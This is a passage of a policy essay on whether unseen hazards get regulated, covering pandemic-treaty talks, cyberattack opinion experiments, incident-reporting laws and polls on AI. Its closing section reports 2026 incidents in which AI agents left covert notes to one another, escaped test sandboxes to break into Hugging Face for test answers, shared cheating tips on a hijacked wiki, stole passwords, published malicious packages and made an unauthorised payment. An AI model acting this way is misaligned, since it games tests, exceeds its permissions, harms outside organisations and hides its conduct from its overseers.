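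The annex would set up a system for countries to share samples and genetic data quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half as a donation. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

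The delay is therefore weak evidence that governments have lost interest in an invisible threat, since they might disagree just as strongly about sharing a visible resource, such as fish or river water. Still, fading urgency could make a compromise harder. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects warned in September about the danger of delay.

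The latest talks went better. After two weeks of meetings in Geneva in November, Brazil's ambassador said negotiators had made considerable progress on pathogen access and benefit sharing, News.at reports. Member states now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, the agreement won't take effect until 60 countries ratify it.

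## Do cyber attacks without physical damage lead to regulation?

Hackers can copy millions of personal records without anyone noticing, but they can also cut off fuel or electricity. Researchers can therefore describe the same kind of attack with or without visible harm and compare people's responses. Most of their experiments measured support for military retaliation or surveillance, not for rules on the companies that hackers attack. The history of legislation shows that an attack can lead to regulation without damaging anything physical, although regulation probably comes faster after visible disruption.

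### Simulated attacks

*Cyberterrorism* (Gross, Canetti and Vashdi, 2017) reported three studies, with 1,124, 909 and 592 participants, in which people watched video clips of simulated attacks. Some attacks caused death and injury, and others caused only economic loss. Both kinds were associated with stress, anxiety, greater perceived risk, and support for internet surveillance, government regulation of the internet and military retaliation. *How Cyberattacks Terrorize* (Canetti, Gross and colleagues, 2017) found that even a simulated hack with no physical harm made people more likely to say they felt threatened.

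*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment comparing cyber attacks with conventional ones. The experiment, run in October 2018, randomly assigned 1,848 adults in the United States, Britain and Israel to five groups. Four groups each watched a different version of a realistic news bulletin about a terrorist attack on a railway. In two versions, a train derailed and seven passengers died. In the other two, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. One version of each outcome blamed a cyber attack, and the other blamed a conventional attack. The fifth group saw no video. Participants then rated their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes against the attackers. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

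| Attack in the video | Support for strikes | Anger | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, seven deaths | 3.42 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| Cyber, seven deaths | 3.26 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Conventional, theft | 3.23 | 2.17 | 3.11 |
| Cyber, theft | 3.02 | 1.82 | 2.96 |
| No video | 3.33 | 1.36 | 2.35 |

Adjusted for politics, age and other characteristics, support for strikes was 0.393 points lower after the cyber theft than after the deadly conventional attack. It was 0.153 points lower after the deadly cyber attack, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079). Shandler and colleagues concluded that there is a "lethality threshold", meaning that people want retaliation as much as after a conventional attack only if the cyber attack kills someone.

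A simpler explanation, that the method of attack and the harm it causes affect support separately, fits the figures equally well. Cyber attacks reduced support by 0.187 points compared with conventional ones, and theft reduced it by 0.208 points compared with deaths. The sum, 0.395, is almost exactly the gap in support between the cyber theft and the deadly conventional attack, so deaths seem to matter about as much whichever method the attackers use. The effects are also modest. A difference of two points on a seven-point scale of political views changed support more than any of the videos did, and in the American sample no difference between the videos was statistically significant.

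People who saw no video supported strikes about as strongly as those who saw a deadly attack. Shandler and colleagues suspected that the group without a video was imagining an attack with many casualties, and a follow-up study with 737 people supported this. An unspecified cyber attack may therefore alarm people more than a detailed report of a theft.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of physical damage from the effect of deaths, because no version included a train wreck without deaths. It is also unclear why people wanted retaliation. Shandler and colleagues attributed it to anger rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, but the group that saw no video supported strikes despite being the least angry.

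### Retaliation, surveillance or regulation?

People who support missile strikes on hackers may have no opinion about how a railway should protect its computers. *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring demand for regulation. In the study, 1,022 Israelis watched simulated television reports of lethal or non-lethal attacks on national infrastructure. The reports made people feel more threatened, which increased their support for strict cybersecurity regulation. Those who saw lethal attacks tended to favour requiring the government to alert citizens, while those who saw non-lethal attacks were more supportive of oversight. Attacks without deaths can therefore increase demand for rules, though some of these policies would restrict citizens' privacy as well as companies' conduct.

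*Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (Snider, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a virtual reality experiment that tested whether an invisible method of attack matters when the harm is visible. The experiment placed 163 Israelis in a simulated railway station. For 118, a train derailed and exploded, and a news report blamed the seven deaths on either a bomb or hackers. The other 45 saw the train arrive safely. Afterwards, all participants said whether they thought security cameras were justified and whether the state should monitor private conversations on social networks.

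Average support for surveillance did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who saw little threat to the nation supported surveillance more after the bomb than after the hack, but those who saw a serious threat showed no such difference. With only 59 people in each attack group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is consistent with the response to COVID-19, when people could see the harm but not the virus.

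Uncertainty can add to the fear of cyber attacks. *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Carly Wayne that linked this fear to feeling helpless when faced with very complex systems. This is evidence about perceived risk rather than support for regulation, since people who feel helpless might demand stricter rules or stop thinking about the problem. Shandler and colleagues also combined 18 of their own experiments, with 6,020 participants, and concluded that cyber attacks can cause as much distress as conventional terrorism. They measured distress after simulated attacks, so the results do not show how long it would last.

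Real attacks provide some evidence too. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (2022), public trust fell after a 2020 attack that disabled a hospital's computers in Düsseldorf, although it did no lasting physical damage. Early reports blamed the attack for the death of a patient whom an ambulance had to take to another city, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her.

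In an experiment in three countries, people applied the word "terrorism" to leaks of sensitive data as readily as to attacks that caused explosions, but avoided it when the attacker was unknown (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, 2023). As in the dispute over radioactive soil in Vernon, having someone to blame may matter more than being able to see the hazard.

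### Which security hazards do people dread?

Most people are more likely to encounter fraud or malicious software than terrorism. In *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour* (2017), van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues asked 436 British and American students to rate 16 online hazards on scales from 1 to 7, much like those in the earlier psychometric studies. The table gives the students' average ratings for six of the hazards. A keylogger secretly records what someone types, a botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and a zero-day attack exploits a flaw before software developers know about it.

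| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.94 | 5.22 | 3.86 |
| Keylogger | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.97 |
| Virus | 5.54 | 4.47 | 3.98 |
| Botnet | 5.45 | 4.78 | 5.28 |
| Zero-day attack | 5.27 | 4.90 | 5.19 |
| Cookie | 3.39 | 2.76 | 3.87 |

The students felt moderate or high dread of most of the 16 hazards, and thought the people exposed knew only a moderate amount about them. They found viruses the most familiar and zero-day attacks the newest. Keyloggers and cookies both work out of sight on a computer, but the students dreaded keyloggers far more, probably because a stolen password can do much more damage than a record of websites visited.

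Across the 16 hazards, average perceived risk has a correlation of 0.94 with dread and only 0.09 with how little the people exposed know about them. The correlation with dread falls to 0.70 when cookies and two other mild hazards are excluded. For physical hazards, too, dread predicts perceived risk much better than unfamiliarity does.

Averages may again exaggerate the importance of dread. When van Schaik and colleagues analysed individual ratings and held the other scales constant, severity of consequences was the strongest predictor of perceived risk, and greater dread no longer predicted greater perceived risk. They did not ask whether students could observe each hazard or wanted the government to regulate it.

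### Colonial Pipeline and Equifax

On May 7, 2021, employees of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom demand on the company's computers. Its pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The hackers had locked business systems, not the equipment that controlled the pumps, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on May 12.

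Before the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks of the attack, it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and look for weaknesses in their defences. In July, a second directive required specific protections against ransomware.

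The breach at Equifax, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments, had no visible physical effect. In 2017, hackers stole information on about 147 million Americans, including many people's Social Security numbers. Equifax announced the theft in September, more than a month after discovering it. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and the FBI said it had seen no evidence that they had used the data.

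Congress held hearings on the Equifax breach but did not pass a general law on data security. In May 2018, it required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free, as part of an act that mainly loosened banking rules. New York imposed its cybersecurity rules on credit bureaus the following month. In 2019, Equifax agreed to settle with federal and state authorities for at least $575 million.

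The contrast suggests that empty petrol stations sped up regulation, but the TSA could also act without a new law. Legislation passed after the September 11 attacks already allowed it to issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation. A general data security law required a vote in Congress, where members disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. A similar dispute had delayed oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill.

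Some earlier and later breaches also led to rules without any visible disruption.

| Attack | Effect that the public could see | Early official response |
|---|---|---|
| California state payroll records, 2002 | None | A state law on notifying victims of data breaches, the same year |
| Equifax, 2017 | None | Free credit freezes and New York security rules, 2018 |
| SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020 | None | A presidential order on software sold to the government, May 2021 |
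| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel shortages | TSA directives, May and July 2021 |

The California breach exposed the personal details of about 265,000 state employees, who did not learn of it for weeks. By 2018, every US state required organisations to notify people whose data had been stolen. State legislators had regulated how organisations respond to an invisible theft long before the TSA set binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines. The victims of a data breach are easy to list even when their losses are invisible, and notifying them costs a company much less than rebuilding its computer systems.

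Russian spies used software updates from the company SolarWinds to enter government networks. The spying caused no shortages or blackouts, but after the breach, officials began preparing an executive order that required stricter security for software the federal government buys. President Joe Biden signed it five days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, so it is easy to overstate the shutdown's role in the order.

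### Incident-reporting laws

In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had shown that the government depended on companies to tell it about attacks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, weeks before the act passed, added urgency, so Colonial was only one of several influences.

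CIRCIA left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that it estimated would cover more than 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, including the government's costs. Business groups objected that the rule covered too many companies and duplicated other requirements. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and set a new target of May 2026. The rule was still unfinished in early 2026, nearly four years after Congress passed the act. Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect.

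Other agencies moved faster. In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission used its existing powers to require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it was important to investors. The rule covers stolen data as well as disrupted services, so companies may have to disclose an incident even if it isn't visible.

The European Union acted without an event comparable to the Colonial shutdown. It adopted its first cybersecurity directive for essential services in 2016. The European Commission proposed a stricter replacement, NIS2, in December 2020, and it became law two years later. NIS2 covers 18 sectors and requires organisations to manage their cyber risks and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10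 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Member states have been slower to put NIS2 into national law. The deadline was October 17, 2024, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report full compliance. It sent further warnings to 19 of them in May 2025. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive. Adopting a law on an unseen hazard may therefore be easier than deciding which companies must obey it.

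### Did warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" distort policy?

American officials had warned of catastrophic cyber attacks for decades before the Colonial Pipeline attack. Conway's *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?* cites a 1991 prediction by the US National Academy of Sciences that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". In 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that could dismantle the power grid, transport, financial networks and government.

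Sean Lawson, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, argues that such warnings distort policy. The people who issue them assume that the public will panic and society will break down if infrastructure fails, but research on blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing shows that people usually cooperate and recover. The warnings also draw attention away from common problems such as theft and espionage. Comparing hacking to war encourages governments to give the military too large a role, when better-protected computers and faster repairs might do more good.

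The 2021 fuel shortage partly supports Lawson. Drivers hoarded petrol, which made the shortage worse, but supplies recovered within weeks and society did not break down.

One reply is that physical destruction is the wrong measure of harm. Shandler and colleagues argue that even minor attacks can cause serious distress, and they adopt the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's comparison of frequent small attacks to a termite infestation. This is a good reason to take ordinary attacks seriously, but it does little to support predictions of catastrophe. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, Shandler says that people who face the unknown "conjure visions of doom". If fear is part of the harm, officials who exaggerate the danger may add to it.

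A better defence of the warnings is that hackers have shown they can disrupt infrastructure. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to more than 200,000 customers for several hours. In 2024, American agencies said Chinese government hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. Officials cannot responsibly wait for such an attack before warning about it. If companies improve their security in response, the warning may later look exaggerated.

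The warnings did not quickly produce strict rules for American companies. In his speech, Panetta urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that the Senate had blocked two months earlier, even though its sponsors had made its security standards voluntary. The Senate blocked it again a month later. Business groups opposed the bill as a step towards costly regulation, and warnings of a hypothetical disaster did not overcome their opposition. Lawson's argument is more persuasive about the kind of policy warnings encourage, such as military preparations, than about how much regulation they produce.

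## How does the public judge the risks of AI?

Americans want stricter rules for AI by a wide margin, but most do not consider it a leading issue. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), yet only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. If people neglect hazards they cannot see, one would expect AI to be a low priority, but one would not expect such strong support for regulating it.

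### Dreaded, unknown or both?

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) describe AI as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel they can barely control. That would put AI near nuclear reactors, high on both unknown risk and dread risk. However, they based this description on risk perception theory and earlier research, and did not ask people to rate AI alongside other hazards.

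Other surveys suggest that AI would score high on dread. In one, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its score on unknown risk is harder to guess. Few users know how an AI system produces its answers, but a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). Daily use could also make people dread AI less, as with microwave ovens.

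In a 2025 psychometric study, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, judging how likely, risky, beneficial and valuable each development would be. Across the statements, average risk and benefit ratings together accounted for about 96% of the variation in average value ratings, and benefit counted for more than risk. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference.

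None of these ratings covered observability, which the original survey of 30 hazards also omitted. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would judge a harm differently if they could see it, though it does show that they weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

Some of the concern about AI may also have little to do with AI itself. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, 43%, were "Concerned Pragmatists", and another 29% were in the "Extreme Alarm" group. People who were more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding, more serious. Speeding cars are visible, so invisibility cannot explain why the same people worry about both.

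### Support for regulation in seven countries

The largest recent experiment on rules for AI concerned unpredictability, which is related to intangibility. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above 4.

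Participants then compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. In this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary the features at random so that they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

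| Country | Average support for regulation | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, weakly | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
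| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Overall, participants chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This figure understates their preference for safety when the two aims competed, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap was about 21 points (12/0.57), which means that participants chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. This is a clear majority but not a consensus, and participants rated even the less popular options above the midpoint.

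Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly, as did those who thought its consequences were unpredictable. This is some of the best evidence that uncertainty about AI increases demand for protection. But they split the sample by one opinion at a time, and people who find AI unpredictable probably also find it risky, so perceived risk could explain some or all of the apparent effect of unpredictability. Some hazards, such as earthquakes, are also unpredictable without being invisible.

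People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than those who did not, so ignorance does not seem to explain this support. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference to support.

### Slowing AI down or banning it

People can agree that AI requires regulation without supporting any particular rule. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to examine support for specific measures among 1,099 American adults. The softer measures were public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The stronger ones were bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

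The bans were almost as popular as the slowdown, averaging 4.71 out of 7 against 4.79. This is surprising, since a ban would disrupt the industry far more. Participants may not have thought much about that disruption, since they could agree with a survey statement without facing any consequences.

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk with four statements. Participants agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.07), followed by people in the United States (4.94) and themselves (4.39). They agreed least that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86). The high figure for future generations is hard to reconcile with the idea that people disregard delayed harm. The extinction figure is not directly comparable with the others, because that statement used the word "likely" and the others used "may".

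In the AIMS survey, perceived risk from AI correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans. For the 30 hazards that Slovic and colleagues studied, the correlation between an individual's perceived risk and desire for less risk averaged 0.43. People's fears about AI may predict their policy preferences unusually well, but some of the difference is probably due to the AIMS researchers averaging several questions, which removes some of the noise in individual answers.

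Perceived risk still predicted support for restrictions on AI after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for trust, age, politics and other characteristics. An increase of 1.62 points (one standard deviation) in perceived risk predicted an increase of about 0.8 points in support for a slowdown (0.49 standard deviations) and about 1.0 points in support for bans (0.59 standard deviations). The survey cannot show which opinion came first, and people who already want to stop AI may call it dangerous for that reason.

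The results on trust depend more on the statistical model. With other opinions held constant, people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of both a slowdown and bans. Without those adjustments, trust and support were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.05 for a slowdown and −0.01 for bans, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and their products, which makes them less eager for restrictions. Raising trust in institutions generally might therefore do little to increase support for regulation.

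### Fear of losing control in Germany

Once nearly everyone wants some regulation, fear may affect how strict they want it to be. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect related variables, and the probability of each answer depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it:

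P(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*Xₙ* | parents of *Xₙ*).

The "parents" of an answer are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The researchers first ruled out some arrows, such as one from opinions about AI to age, and a computer program then chose the arrows that best fitted the data. The network describes which answers are associated and does not prove that one causes another.

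About 90% of the Germans surveyed wanted legal requirements for AI, and about 70% at least somewhat feared that it would become uncontrollable. This fear was by far the best predictor of what people thought of the European Union's planned rules. Among those who strongly feared losing control, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear.

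Yet fear hardly affected whether people wanted any legal requirements at all. Combining the probabilities in the network puts support at about 91% among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful. Researchers who only ask whether AI needs rules could therefore miss a large difference in how much regulation people want.

Many of these opinions were probably not firm. Only 23% of people had heard of the EU rules, but just 8% answered "don't know" when asked their opinion of them.

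### American opinion in 2026

American polls in the autumn of 2026 consistently found that people wanted more government control of AI. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that support for more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025. Supporters included 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans, and 57% of people who said they loved the technology.

In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on September 24–28, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half of registered voters in a separate poll that month thought AI was moving too fast. A new group launched by the politician Alex Bores commissioned the second poll, so the lower figure is unlikely to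 reflect a bias against regulation.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7 wanted new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

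Support for regulation can remain high when a question mentions a drawback. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But slower development is a vague drawback that mainly affects other people. The pollsters did not ask whether people would pay more for AI products or give up using them.

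### How high a priority is AI?

AI became a higher priority for Americans during 2026 but remained well below the cost of living. In Navigator's polls, the share who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. During this period, AI agents caused a series of incidents, company leaders called for a slowdown, and data centres became an issue in the election campaign, so the polls cannot show what caused the increase.

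Other polls used different questions. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November elections. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In October, AP-NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote.

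| Date in 2026 | Who answered | What they chose | AI | Highest-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Senior congressional staff | Voters' top three issues | 6% | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |
| July | Registered voters | One issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | The economy, 29% |
| October | Americans, for Navigator | Top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
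| October | Adults, for AP-NORC | Issues most important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

The polls in the table can't be compared to show a trend because they let people choose different numbers of issues, and people who can choose more are more likely to include AI. Someone whose fourth concern is AI would not mention it when Pew asks for one. The Navigator series is better evidence of a rise, since it asked the same question each time. Even in September, though, AI came last of 13 issues in the poll that Gold reports. The economy, health care and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities in October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

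Most people who want AI regulated do not consider it urgent. While 66% wanted more regulation, only 21% put AI in their top five issues in October. Even if everyone in that 21% wanted more regulation, they would be only about a third of its supporters, so at least two-thirds of supporters ranked five other issues higher. This helps explain why 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). A voter can prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, and still choose the opponent because of grocery prices.

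Intangibility alone does not explain AI's low rank. Navigator found that crime and taxes were each a priority for about as many people as AI was, even though crime has named victims and taxes appear on payslips. The cost of living outranked all three, probably because it affects nearly everyone every week.

### Data centres

Data centres are at least one part of the AI industry that people can see. They are large buildings that use a great deal of electricity and often water. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed building one for AI in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted by EconoTimes, said that the public's acceptance of AI is tested once the technology has "a physical address". Boudreau found that opposition to local construction had jumped since December, and that most Americans wanted to slow or halt it.

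Visibility may have helped turn unease about AI into local opposition, but data centres also raise worries that are separate from AI itself. Residents may fear higher electricity bills or a water shortage, and would probably object to a factory that used as much power and water. A proposed building also gives them a decision to oppose and a company to blame, as the plan to store radioactive soil did in Vernon.

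In the polls, more people supported independent safety standards than opposed a local data centre, although the two questions involve very different trade-offs. These results don't show that people care more about data centres than about the less visible risks.

### Present harms and loss of control

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation. A future AI system that escapes human control is much harder to picture than job losses or scams, which have identifiable victims. If intangibility weakened demand for regulation, people should care less about keeping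 AI under control than about protecting workers, but the poll found no such difference.

People could call everything very important in these ratings, but Navigator also asked respondents to choose their two biggest concerns. Safety and security came first at 44%, ahead of the economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn skills, at 35% each. The safety category combined cyber attacks and scams with AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show which of these worried people most.

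People worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own when pollsters ask about the two separately. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans had significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This could be because misuse is easier to imagine, because people think it is more likely, or because they have already received a fraudulent message written by AI.

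Some critics have argued that warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made this argument. The argument would fit Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed 10,800 participants across three experiments news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic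 risks.

This is good evidence that reading about one kind of AI risk does not make people dismiss the other. It is weaker evidence about competition for political attention. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings, so warnings of catastrophe could still displace work on present harms even if the public worries about both.

### Distrust, novelty and jobs

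The polls cannot separate the effect of intangibility from other reasons for wanting AI regulated, such as distrust of AI companies. In Navigator's October poll, when asked to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 21% of Americans chose AI companies, while 48% chose independent experts. People who distrust a company may want it regulated even if they can see exactly what its products do.

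Novelty is another possible reason. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 58% felt anxious about it and 11% felt hopeful, compared with 26% and 40% of frequent users. Using AI may have reassured the frequent users, or people who were already optimistic may have been more willing to try it. Even so, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, which suggests that familiarity would not remove most of the demand for it.

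People may also be thinking of tangible harms, such as unemployment, when they ask for regulation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Researchers could isolate the effect of intangibility with the kind of experiment that Slovic and colleagues proposed for other hazards. All participants would learn of the same AI failure, but some would see footage of the damage while others would read about it in a technical audit. The number of victims, the company responsible and the effect on jobs would stay the same.

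## Has intangibility slowed government action on AI?

The European Union, California and New York passed laws on advanced AI before any company disclosed that its models had broken into someone else's systems on their own, so a lack of visible damage did not stop governments from acting. It did influence which incidents California made companies report, and governments learned of some break-ins months late. Whether it slowed legislation in Congress is harder to judge because lobbying, rivalry with China and other obstacles were also present.

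### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant only to supply software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. The leaders who handled an outage on the server in July did not realise what the agents had been doing. A few days later, during a test of hacking ability, agents used the server to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

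Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

The news prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its records. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. One model took passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic began its review on July 23, notified the organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. In September, it disclosed a fourth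 break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who revealed it | Known harm |
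|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From January | Anthropic, in July and September | Stolen passwords, exposed and deleted data |
| German wiki | About two months, including May and June | Outside researchers and Reuters, in September | Thousands of unwanted edits |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by email on September 10 | An agent read internal files; OpenAI found no access to patient records |
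| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | Stolen passwords and limited private data |

None of these incidents caused any known physical harm, and they were only part of the total. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

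### Governments often learn from the developer

The Medicare breach shows how long news of an AI incident can take to reach a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

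The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI recorded the breach within the first 54 days, at least 29 more passed before the email, and the last nine passed inside the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His complaint was fair, but an unread inbox also added to the delay.

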